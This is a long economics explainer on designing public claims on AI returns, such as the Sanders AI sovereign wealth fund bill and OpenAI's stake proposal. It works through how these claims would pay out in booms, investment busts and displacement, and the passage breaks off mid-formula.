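# Designing public claims on AI returns that survive economic crashes

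## Why a public stake can shrink when people need it

A public claim on AI returns is any right of citizens, or of their government, to a share of the money that artificial intelligence earns. Supporters usually argue from displacement, the loss of jobs or earnings because AI does the work. If machines take over part of people's paid work, they say, those people should own part of the machines. Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) covers one such proposal, a fund that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

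Suppose a household lives on wages of $50,000 a year and owns very little, and the government gives it a stake in AI that pays $1,000 a year. In an ordinary year, the stake adds 2 percent to the household's income. How well it protects the household depends on how much it pays in a year when wages fall.

The stake could take several forms. A share is a slice of ownership in a company, and its price depends on what investors expect the company to earn. A dividend is cash that a company pays to its shareholders. A fund is a pool of assets that someone manages for others; a sovereign wealth fund is one that a state owns and invests for public purposes. With a tax claim, the government collects a percentage of something such as profits or sales without owning any of the company. Each of these can pay for the same $1,000 cheque, but if the money comes from AI companies' earnings, they all shrink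 when those earnings fall short of expectations.

### Three outcomes for AI and wages

Whether the stake gains or loses when wages fall depends on why they fall.

In an AI boom that displaces workers, the technology's success raises AI firms' profits and share prices but also lowers many workers' earnings. A stake in AI shares is then a hedge, meaning an asset that gains value when something else its holder depends on loses value. Economists have modelled AI shares this way, for example in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

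In an AI investment bust, the spending on chips and data centres fails to pay off. Shares fall, companies stop building, and people lose their jobs in the recession that follows, even though no machine has replaced them. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. The article also cites a Deutsche Bank warning from September 2025 that the United States might already have been in recession without the technology industry's AI spending. If that was right, jobs and share prices depended on the same spending. In a Gallup survey cited in the article, 62 percent of Americans said they owned stocks. A public stake made of AI shares would give the other 38 percent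 part of the gains, but it would also expose many of them to falls in the stock market for the first time.

Markets went through a milder version of this in the autumn of 2026. AI shares lost more than $6 trillion between 30 September and 6 November, according to a calculation by the index company MSCI reported in International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell another 2.37 percent. That same day the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 85,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

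One weak month of hiring cannot establish a link between lost jobs and falling AI shares. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, although an economist at ING Bank attributed this more to people leaving the workforce than to hiring. Most shares outside technology rose that day, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 index ended November about 13 percent below its October peak but about 7 percent up on the year, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). The episode does show that AI shares can fall a long way while AI itself keeps improving, because share prices depend on profits.

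That gap between capability and profit makes a third outcome possible, in which AI replaces workers without generating AI profits, and the public's shares fall.

Competition can shrink a public stake. If several companies offer similar AI capabilities, or Chinese rivals offer them for less, buyers get the savings and sellers earn little. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profitability. On that reading, the public would be insuring the AI companies through a fund it thought was protecting the public.

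Profits may also go to foreign companies, or to private ones whose shares the public fund does not own. Or consumer demand may collapse, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models. Suppose ten equal firms sell to one another's workers. One firm replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000, saving $30,000. The worker used to spend $40,000 a year, split evenly among the ten firms, so the firm loses $4,000 in sales and its rivals lose $36,000. Replacing the worker is still profitable for that firm. But when every firm replaces one worker, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000 in sales. Even though all ten can foresee this, each does better by automating, whatever the others do.

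The model is deliberately simple. In its basic version, the owners of firms spend nothing on the sector's goods, which makes the loss of demand about as severe as it could be. Spending by owners, new jobs or government transfers would all reduce this loss. The model is more useful for explaining why mass layoffs need not mean high profits than for forecasting.

### Wrong-way risk and the value of timing

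If a farmer buys hail insurance from a company that insures only farms in the same valley, the storm that ruins the crop also ruins the insurer. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. The reference entry *Wrong way risk* gives the International Swaps and Derivatives Association's definition, under which the risk arises when a bank's exposure to a counterparty (the party that owes payment under a contract) grows as that counterparty's credit worsens. For a public claim, the term has a slightly wider meaning, which is the risk that the claim loses value, or its payer defaults, just when the holder needs it. The household's AI stake carries this risk in a bust and in displacement without AI profits.

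Governments can face the same risk as households, on a larger scale. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, warned in August 2026 that in a long depression transfers from the fund would drop sharply, while tax revenue could fall and the cost of unemployment benefits could rise, as reported in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* (2026).

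Timing matters because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less money. Economists usually express this as the marginal value of wealth, the benefit from one extra dollar. The finance economist John Cochrane defines "bad times" as rises in this value. A common simplifying assumption is that it is inversely proportional to income, so it doubles when income halves.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the household's income is $50,000 in a good year and $25,000 in a bad one. Suppose also that a dollar is worth twice as much to the household in a bad year as in a good one. Three claims that each pay $1,000 a year on average then differ in value, measured in good-year dollars. A claim that pays $2,000 only in good years is worth $1,000, because it pays half the time. A steady $1,000 every year is worth $1,500. A claim that pays $2,000 only in bad years is worth $2,000,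 twice as much as the one that pays only in good years.

In general, write *X* for the payout and *m* for the value of an extra dollar in the year when it arrives. The value of the claim is the average of *m* times *X*, which splits into two parts:

E(*mX*) = E(*m*) E(*X*) + cov(*m*, *X*)

Here E means the average over all possible years, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to move together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. The first part depends only on how much the claim pays on average, and the second only on when it pays. In the example, the covariance adds $500 to the value of the claim that pays in bad years and subtracts $500 from the value of the one that pays in good years. A claim therefore insures its holder only if its payout has a positive covariance with need.

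Ordinary shares tend to fail this test. Investors demand a higher average return to hold them because, as Cochrane puts it in *Macro-Finance*, shares "fall at particularly inconvenient times". In his formula, the amount by which a share's expected return exceeds that of a safe asset equals minus the covariance of the share's return with the marginal value of wealth. The lecture notes *The Consumption Capital Asset Pricing Model (C-CAPM)* reach the same result using consumption. An asset that does well when people are already consuming a lot must offer a higher return, so it sells at a lower price.

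The extra return on shares is substantial. Cochrane calculates that a premium of 4 percent a year multiplies a retirement portfolio 7.4 times over 50 years, and a government that swaps shares for claims that pay out at better times gives up some or all of that gain. But investors earn the premium for accepting losses at bad times, and a household whose wages fall in the same slump is badly placed to accept them.

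Such a household also can't easily fix the problem on its own. Rampini and Viswanathan (*Household Risk Management*, 2016) note that households have limited insurance against shocks to their income and assets, and that poor households have especially little. They attribute this to having to pay for insurance up front, when poor households have more pressing uses for the money.

### The same stake in all three outcomes

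To see how large these effects are, suppose the household's stake is $25,000 of AI shares in a fund that pays out 4 percent of their current value each year, which gives the $1,000. The changes in the table are round assumptions, though the fall in the bust has some basis. In a stress test of a technology sell-off, MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2025) estimated losses of up to 63 percent in semiconductors and other cyclical industries.

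| Outcome | Wages | Payout from stake | Change in wages | Change in payout | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $50,000 | $1,000 | – | – | – |
| AI boom with displacement | $40,000 | $2,500 | −$10,000 | +$1,500 | −$8,500 |
| AI investment bust | $45,000 | $400 | −$5,000 | −$600 | −$5,600 |
| Displacement without AI profits | $40,000 | $500 | −$10,000 | −$500 | −$10,500 |

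In the boom, the stake replaces 15 percent of the lost wages. In the bust, it makes the fall in income 12 percent larger, and in displacement without AI profits, 5 percent larger. A household that received the stake for free is still better off than one with no stake, even if the stake pays only $400. But it is fairer to compare the stake with what the same public money could have bought, such as a claim that pays $1,000 in every scenario.

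A bigger stake does not solve this. The stake would have to pay about $6,700 in an ordinary year to replace the $10,000 of wages lost in the boom. It would then add $4,000 to the household's loss in a bust and about $3,300 in displacement without AI profits. The table also averages over households. One worker may well lose the entire $50,000 while a neighbour loses nothing, and an equal payment to both does little for the one without a job.

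If need is measured as wages lost and the four kinds of year in the table are equally likely, the stake passes the covariance rule. The covariance is positive because the large payout in the boom outweighs the rest. It turns negative if the chance of the boom drops below about 9 percent and the other three kinds of year remain equally likely. Whether the stake passes therefore depends on odds that nobody knows. Positive covariance is also only a minimum requirement, since at equal odds this stake passes and still pays less in two of the three bad years.

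### What a designer can choose

The stake in the table is only one possible design, so none of this settles whether a public claim is a good idea. A designer can separately choose what the fund holds, how it sets payouts, what reserve backs them and who bears the first loss.

Changing what the fund holds is the most direct remedy, but a broad portfolio helps less than one might hope. OMFIF's *The global market tilt towards AI* (2026) finds that share markets are becoming more concentrated in both developed and emerging economies, and MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* of the AI supply chain warns that holdings spread over many countries may share a hidden dependence on AI spending. US government bonds did more to cushion losses in MSCI's scenario, and they also gained on 4 December, as AI shares fell. But investors that day expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.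 Rising rates push bond prices down, so a bust that comes with high inflation could hurt both shares and bonds.

A fund can soften a fall in payments without changing its holdings through its payout rule, the formula that sets how much it pays each year. A rule that pays 4 percent of current value is procyclical, meaning that payments rise and fall with the economy, adding to booms and deepening slumps. After a 60 percent fall, the household's $25,000 is worth $10,000, and its yearly payment drops from $1,000 to $400. The fund could promise $1,000 a year regardless, but that is 10 percent of the remaining $10,000, and without any returns the fund would be empty in ten years.

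A government can avoid selling shares at the bottom by keeping a stabilisation fund, a public reserve of safe assets that it fills in good years and spends in bad ones. Covering the $600 gap for three years would take $1,800 per household, a modest sum next to $25,000. But the government has to set this aside before the fall, and in the meantime the money earns less than shares would have. If the bust comes in the first year, the fund may be empty.

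Somebody still has to bear any remaining loss. Households bear it if their payments shrink, future citizens if the fund sells assets to keep payments up, and taxpayers if the government guarantees the payments, when its own revenue may be falling, as in Tangen's depression. The designer could instead ask AI companies to guarantee the $1,000 by contract, but they would then owe the most in a bust, when they were least able to pay, which is wrong-way risk in the bankers' original sense.

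## The 2026 proposals for an American AI fund

In 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the Republican president and two leading AI companies all supported some form of public stake in AI. Their plans differ widely in size and in what would happen to people's payments in a crash. Only Sanders has put his plan into legal text, so it is the only one outsiders can check line by line.

### OpenAI's fund and OpenAI's shares

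In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper recommending a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake. According to the passage reproduced in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", covering both AI companies and other firms that adopt AI.

Owning shares in the companies that use AI would help most if AI displaced workers without earning AI companies much profit. Suppose competition drives down the price of AI and a bank uses it to halve its office costs. The AI company earns little, but the bank's profits rise, and a fund that owns part of the bank gets some of the gain. The fund would still lose money in an AI investment bust, because ordinary share markets now depend heavily on AI, but it would probably lose less than a fund that held only AI shares. OpenAI describes its ideas in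 *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory" and does not specify where the fund's first money would come from.

The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had talked with the White House about giving the government 5 percent of its equity and wanted other AI firms to do the same, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware calculated that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. None of the other companies had indicated that they would join.

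A stake of that size would give households very little. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, it would distribute $2.1 billion among some 342 million Americans, or about $6 each.

It is also unclear what citizens would receive. Quartz (2026) describes one version as a government fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which turns the state's oil money into yearly dividends for residents. Alaska's fund owns a broad mix of assets, so a faithful copy would sell most of the donated AI shares and buy other assets. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions the possibility of instead putting the shares into Trump accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children. Each family would then own its shares directly, with no payout rule or reserve to soften a crash.

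### What the Sanders bill would create

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective work, so the public should own a large part of those companies. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of all its shares.

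Suppose a company with 100 shares issues another 100 to pay the tax. It receives no money for them, so its total value doesn't change, but each old share now represents half as much of the company. The existing shareholders therefore bear the tax.

Private shareholders lose value again whenever the company issues more shares. If the company sells $10 billion of new shares, it has to give the fund an equal number for free. This keeps the fund's stake at half, but it moves $5 billion of value from private shareholders to the fund. A loss-making company may badly need new investors in a bust, and this rule could push it to borrow instead. If it then failed, its lenders would get their money back before any shareholder, including the fund.

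The fund would own almost nothing except AI. Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, and the public would get half of only the AI business. That could deprive the fund of the steadiest profits. Zuckerman points out that the technology giants make most of their money from products other than AI, such as Microsoft's software and Apple's phones. A single chip company could also dominate the fund. If Nvidia is worth $5 trillion, half of it would be more than a third of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects the fund to hold.

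The bill spreads risk among American AI companies. Any firm that passes $200 million in AI sales would have to hand over half its shares, so if a start-up took OpenAI's customers, the fund would own half of the start-up too. This is an advantage over a stake in one company. Spreading risk this way doesn't help if all the companies lose value at once, and it probably wouldn't help if a Chinese rival won the market.

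The payout rule sets a yearly amount equal to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus its running costs. The average covers the month-end values within a single fiscal year, so it smooths over months but doesn't carry a good year's gains into a bad one. The bill sets up no reserve, though a safe one could build up unintentionally if Congress left dividends unspent, because a general rule for federal trust funds puts idle cash into government bonds.

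The bill also gives the fund's managers no express power to sell shares or buy other assets, so a manager who wanted to diversify before a crash would be relying on a generous reading of the law. One clause provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, which doesn't plainly forbid a voluntary sale. The managers also have a general duty to run the fund with solvency as one of their goals.

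Nobody would be entitled to a direct payment, because Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead.

### Five percent of a smaller fund

A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund's starting value at $7 trillion. Paying out five percent a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,020 per American. If the shares fell by 53 percent, a figure that comes from Norway's sovereign wealth fund, $3.29 trillion would remain and the annual payment would drop to about $480.

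Averaging the fund's value within the year delays part of the cut. If the fund falls to $3.29 trillion in twelve equal monthly steps, its average value over the year is about $5 trillion, so the payment is about $730 that year and $480 the next. If the crash comes in the first month, averaging hardly delays the cut. Congress also couldn't know the year's average until the year ended, so it would have to use a forecast or pay late.

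The Treasury could value unlisted companies at the price of their most recent share sale, and would only have to revalue them once a year. The fund's official value could therefore stay high for months after investors had lowered their own valuations. This smoothing would keep people's payments up for longer, but they would be based on a value at which the fund could not sell.

The government could instead keep paying $350 billion regardless of share prices. After the fall, that would be 10.6 percent of the fund each year. The table compares the two rules under simplified assumptions: share prices stay 53 percent down for three years and then fully recover, the companies pay no dividends, and the fund sells shares to make every payment. In the fourth year, both versions pay 5 percent of current value.

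| Year | Payment at 5% of value | Shares left | Fixed payment | Shares left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1,020 | 100% | $1,020 | 100% |
| First year of slump | $480 | 95% | $1,020 | 89% |
| Second year | $460 | 90% | $1,020 | 79% |
| Third year | $430 | 86% | $1,020 | 68% |
| Prices recover | $880 | 81% | $700 | 65% |

The fixed payment gives each person about $1,700 more during the slump, when the money is probably worth most to them. Afterwards they get about $180 a year less, because the fund sold many shares at low prices. That could be a good trade for someone who has just lost a job, but it is a bad one for a child who will live off the fund for decades.

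Either payment would replace only a small share of American workers' earnings, which totaled almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Zuckerman. The full $350 billion would replace about 3 percent of that, and the reduced payout after a crash about 1.4 percent.

### Where the cash would come from

Because share prices reflect expected profits, a company that loses money today can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars without paying its owners anything. People can't pay rent with a rise in the fund's market value, so the fund needs a way to turn that rise into cash.

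Dividends are the simplest source, but the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion, because private investors would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share.

Several of the AI companies have no profits to pay out. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was on course for its first profitable quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but a securities filing in November showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third.

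If the companies paid dividends worth 1 percent of their market value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person. Unless it sold shares, it could pay no more than that, well short of the advertised $1,000. The payment would be steadier, because dividends usually change less than share prices, but companies might stop paying dividends altogether in a severe bust.

The fund could use its votes to demand larger dividends. A company without profits would then have to borrow the money or raise it from new investors, which would weaken it just before a possible crash. Selling shares would avoid this but shrink the fund, and regular sales of this size could push share prices down. Congress could also borrow the missing money to fund the cheques, but future taxpayers would have to service the debt.

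### Who bears a fall in value

Sanders's staff respond to worries about a bubble in the bill's summary, writing that if the companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." The same sentence appears in his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders has been blunter, saying "We're not going to lose any money" even in a bust (The Online Citizen, *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms*, 2026).

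He is right that the government would pay nothing for the shares. If it had borrowed $100 billion to buy them, a 53 percent fall would leave it with $47 billion of shares and $100 billion of debt. Under the bill, it would have the same $47 billion of shares and no debt. Shareholders don't owe a failed company's debts, so the fund could never be worth less than zero. The bill also bans using the fund's money for bailouts.

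But shareholders, not the company, bear a fall in its share price, and the fund would own half the shares. In the example, the fund would lose $3.7 trillion in value, and the yearly payout would fall by about $185 billion, or $540 per person, in the middle of a recession. That is wrong-way risk even though nobody paid for the stake, because people who had come to count on $1,020 would lose more than half of it when their jobs were least secure.

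A fall in AI shares such as Nvidia's could also strain the federal budget. If Congress used the fund for direct payments, it could let them shrink. If it used the fund for health care, patients would still need the same care, so Congress would have to cut treatment, raise taxes or borrow.

Supporters can fairly reply that $480 is better than nothing. This defence is strongest for OpenAI's idea, which, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, would rely on donated shares rather than taxpayer funding. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) also describes a stake that the government would hold without paying cash.

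The defence is weaker for a compulsory 50 percent stake. Many existing shareholders are ordinary savers, whose AI shares would lose about half their value on the first day. The Treasury would also lose some future tax, since private investors pay tax on their gains and the fund would not. The bill is therefore not free, though it may still be a good bargain for people who own no shares.

A government that is given $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares and keeps them is in the same position as one that is given $42.6 billion in cash and spends it all on OpenAI. Once there was an open market for the shares, the government could sell them gradually and buy safer assets. Selling $7 trillion of shares would take many years, because fast sales would drive down the price. That is a reason to start early, but the bill contains no plan for selling the shares.

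### The stake the government already has

Allison Schrager makes a more basic objection in a June 2026 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. The government already profits when AI does well, because it taxes AI companies' profits, their employees' pay and their shareholders' gains, and it collects more from other industries if AI makes them more productive. In Schrager's words, the government is "already long AI because it is long GDP growth" (being "long" something means gaining when its price rises). An AI fund would double the bet, and a country running a deficit would have to borrow the money for it. Schrager would rather the government bet on something that does well when AI does badly, and suggests call centres or organic farms.

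The bill would add to this exposure. Suppose an AI company earns $100 in taxable profit. Federal corporate tax takes $21. With half the shares, the public would also own half of the remaining $79, for a total claim of $60.50. If profit drops to $40 the next year, tax yields $8.40 and the stake $15.80. The public's claim falls by $36.30, compared with $12.60 with the tax alone. The stake leaves the public with more money in both years, but makes its income from AI fall almost three times as far.

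The borrowed-money argument fits some plans better than others. Vice President JD Vance has a vaguer idea, which Schrager also discusses, for the government to buy shares in AI companies, and that would mean borrowing. Under the Sanders bill or an OpenAI donation, the government would get shares without borrowing, but it could still sell them to pay off debt. At 4 percent interest, retiring $42.6 billion of debt would save $1.7 billion a year in booms and busts alike, so keeping the shares has a similar cost to buying them on credit.

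Schrager's case is strongest in an AI investment bust, when tax receipts and the fund would shrink together. It is less convincing in an AI boom that displaces workers, because the government also relies on taxes on wages. Suppose AI shifts $100 of income from wages to AI profits, and federal taxes take about 25 percent of wages. The Treasury loses $25 of tax on wages and gains $21 of tax on profits, leaving it $4 worse off before counting any growth. Owning half the shares would bring in another $39.50, so the fund would hedge the government as well as workers against that outcome.

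Nobody knows which effect would be larger. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine how several combinations of faster growth, job displacement and a larger share of income for owners of capital would affect federal debt. They call the size and timing of AI's economic effects highly uncertain. That uncertainty counts against Schrager's confidence that the government already stands to benefit from AI, and against putting an entire public fund into one industry.

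### Taxing more widely instead

The economist Dean Baker shares Sanders's politics but rejects his fund. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says he thinks AI is probably in a massive bubble. By his figures, Nvidia's market value peaked at around 20 percent of American GDP, while Microsoft's stayed below 6 percent in the late-1990s technology boom. Size alone doesn't prove that a company's shares are overpriced, since large profits can justify a large market value, but the comparison does show how much more wealth now depends on a single company.

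Baker also doubts that AI will displace many workers. If he is right on both points, the outcome to prepare for is the investment bust, in which an AI fund does worst. His worry that the fund would channel money to technology billionaires is harder to reconcile with the bill, which pays their companies nothing for the shares and rules out bailouts. That worry applies better to a plan to buy shares at boom prices.

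He would rather tax every company's profits through its shares. Under a 25 percent tax, a company would give the government non-voting shares equal to 25 percent of its stock, and the government would receive the same dividends per share as other shareholders. The government's income would then come from the whole economy. If cheap AI made banks and shops more profitable while AI companies struggled, the government would collect from the banks and shops. A general recession would still reduce its receipts.

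Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, object to government ownership of AI shares mainly on political grounds. They argue that a government that depends on income from AI shares will want those shares to rise and will go easy on the companies. They would instead raise money through taxes and have public institutions build AI models to compete with private ones. As possible taxes, they mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal for a levy on data centres' energy use and a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process.

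The proposed token and energy taxes are not presented as protection against a crash, but they would have an advantage in one. If AI companies halve their prices and customers use twice as much AI, the companies' revenue stays the same and their profits may vanish, but a fixed tax per token brings in twice as much. The public would therefore still get paid if AI displaced workers without making AI companies profitable, which is when a fund of AI shares would pay least. In an investment bust, tax revenue would depend on whether people kept using the data centres already built. More efficient chips would reduce the revenue from an energy tax, though.

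### Anthropic's accounts and its safety net

The Sanders bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who support the general idea of an AI sovereign wealth fund, because the company had earlier proposed such funds. However, Anthropic's June 2026 summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, mentions "sovereign wealth models" only as one possible response to unprecedented unemployment, and the company says it is less certain about the right answers in that scenario. Gizmodo notes that Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that worst case.

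Anthropic does want wider use of individual investment accounts now. In its full policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends extending the new federal accounts for children to young workers and people in jobs exposed to AI, and allowing AI shares as one source of funding. Owners could withdraw money for retraining or relocation. In a bust, those who lost their jobs could be forced to sell shares at low prices to pay for retraining. After a 53 percent fall, a worker's $5,000 of AI shares would be worth $2,350.

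Anthropic accepts that these accounts would not cushion near-term displacement and says they need income support alongside them. For unemployment of around 10 percent, it suggests extending unemployment benefits automatically. Those payments would rise with unemployment, whatever happened to AI shares, and would go to people who had lost work, which makes them much closer to insurance than any of the funds. But the government would have to find the money during the slump.

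Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Both taxes would bring in less after a crash in AI profits and share prices.

### Where the plans stand

Discussing a public stake in AI companies in June 2026, President Trump said that if the companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich". Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that he planned to meet the companies, but that no legal mechanism existed for distributing their shares to citizens. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, without mentioning AI as a reason. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order cannot create such a fund (quoted in Leddy,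 *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Ma (2026) reported that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the Sanders bill but admitted that the idea appeals even to conservatives.

No law had created an American AI fund by early December 2026. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Roll Call (2026) noted when he released it. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Sanders has also turned to seeking a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He plans to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. A pause could itself reduce the value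 of AI shares, including any the public owned by then.

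## Do AI shares insure workers against AI?

The case for paying the public in AI shares is strongest if the shares soar in the same years that AI takes people's jobs. *Hedging the Singularity*, a 2026 paper by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models that idea mathematically. Chen suggests that AI shares may be so expensive because investors buy them partly as insurance against AI.

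AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen says in the preface that he gave them a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests, and they drafted and revised the rest in a loop. He fixed a handful of errors by hand and admits that one formal result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written unless one leaves out the risk of human extinction. The share prices don't depend on that result, and re-solving the equations gives the same main figures.

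### A leap that shrinks the household's slice

In the model, a typical household lives on wages and some listed shares. A group of AI owners holds private stakes, such as founders' shares, that the household cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", which here means a sudden leap in AI's productivity. In the baseline, the leap raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it. A household that consumed $50,000 a year would then consume half of $75,000, or $37,500, which is 25 percent less.

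Listed AI shares also gain from the same event. Before the leap, they pay 15 percent of all dividends. The leap shifts a fifth of the other 85 percent to them, raising their share to 32 percent, and total dividends grow by half. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while those of other companies rise by only 20 percent.

Chen also assumes that people strongly dislike losses. The value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the fourth power of consumption, so after consumption falls by 25 percent, an extra dollar is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times as much as before. The remaining inputs are 2 percent growth a year and a household that values next year's wellbeing at 96 percent of this year's.

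Investors will pay extra for a share whose dividends triple when they most need money. The table shows the resulting price-dividend ratios (a share's price divided by its annual dividend).

| Yearly chance of the leap | AI shares | Other shares | AI price relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

A 1 percent yearly chance of a leap in AI, which adds up to about 26 percent over a 30-year career, is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to others. If one leap in five wiped out humanity, the price ratio would drop to 1.7, because nobody would be alive to use the dividends in those cases.

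The doubling also shows what the insurance costs. At a 1 percent chance of a leap, $1,000 buys either AI shares that pay $38 a year or other shares that pay $75. After a leap, the AI shares pay $121 a year and the others $90. The buyer of AI shares therefore gives up $37 in each year before the leap to get about $31 more in each year after it. Even a public fund that got its shares for free would bear this cost.

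A stake would also give the household little protection. If it paid $1,000 before the leap, it would pay $3,200 afterwards, and the extra $2,200 would replace less than a fifth of the $12,500 that the household lost. Chen's household could insure itself properly only by owning the private stakes, which receive much of the gain.

A tax could reach those stakes. In Chen's extension of the model, the government taxes AI owners after the leap and wastes part of the revenue. By his formula, if the household starts with 70 percent of all consumption, the leap would leave it 25 percent worse off without a tax, but about 10 percent better off with a 30 percent tax, even with 15 percent of the revenue wasted. He suggests designing such transfers in advance, but the tax would raise little in a bust.

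### Adding a crash to the model

Short of extinction, nothing in Chen's model makes AI shares collapse, so it leaves out the AI investment bust. The covariance rule provides a way to add one. Each unusual kind of year contributes to the covariance in proportion to how likely it is, how much more a dollar is worth in it, and how far the payout moves. The leap counts in the stake's favour and the bust against it. For small probabilities, the stake insures its holder if

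*p*₁(*m*₁ − 1)*x* > *p*₂(*m*₂ − 1)*y*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly chances of the leap and the bust, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the values of an extra dollar in each, where a dollar in a normal year counts as 1. The payout rises by a fraction *x* in the leap and falls by a fraction *y* in the bust.

Chen's figures give *m*₁ of about 3.2 and *x* of 2.2, so the leap scores 2.16 × 2.2, or 4.75. Suppose the bust cuts payouts by 53 percent, the Norwegian stress-test figure applied earlier to the Sanders fund, and cuts the household's consumption by 10 percent. An extra dollar is then worth 1/0.9⁴, or 1.52, and the bust scores 0.52 × 0.53, or 0.28. The ratio of the two scores is about 17, so the hedge fails only if the bust is more than about 17 times as likely as the leap.

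The ratio is so high because a 10 percent cut in consumption makes an extra dollar only a little more valuable, and because a payout can more than triple but can't fall by more than 100 percent. At a 1 percent chance of the leap, the approximation slightly understates how well the stake insures workers, since the full covariance turns negative only when the yearly chance of a bust reaches about 22 percent.

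But few people experience the average. Someone who loses a job in the bust and has to cut spending by 40 percent values an extra dollar 7.7 times as much as in a normal year. For that person the bust scores 3.56 and the break-even ratio drops to 1.3, so AI shares stop being insurance once the bust is more than 1.3 times as likely as the leap.

The result also depends on the payout rule. Dividends rise 3.2-fold, but the Sanders bill would pay a percentage of market value. After the leap, AI companies already pay 32 percent of all dividends and have less room to grow in the next leap, so investors pay about $19.50 per dollar of dividends instead of $26.50. Share prices therefore rise only about 2.35-fold.

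| Who bears the bust | Average value of an extra dollar in the bust | Break-even ratio if payouts follow dividends | Break-even ratio if payouts follow share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone consumes 10% less | 1.5 | 17 | 10.5 |
| A quarter of people consume 40% less, the rest are unaffected | 2.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| One worker who consumes 40% less | 7.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The first two rows describe the same average loss, but concentrating it on a quarter of the population makes the stake a much worse hedge, because the dollars are lost where people value them most. But a leap would also hit some people harder than others. If Chen's 25 percent fall also consisted of 40 percent losses for some and none for the rest, the ratio in the second row would recover from 5.3 to about 10.

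The gap narrows but remains if people are less averse to losses. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, the break-even ratio is about 12 for the household that loses 10 percent and about 2 for the worker who loses 40 percent.

### The shares a worker already owns

Most workers' largest asset is their future pay. Portfolio theory has a standard rule for how much such a person should put into a risky share:

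*A* = *μ*(*W* + *H*)/(*γσ*²) − *βH*

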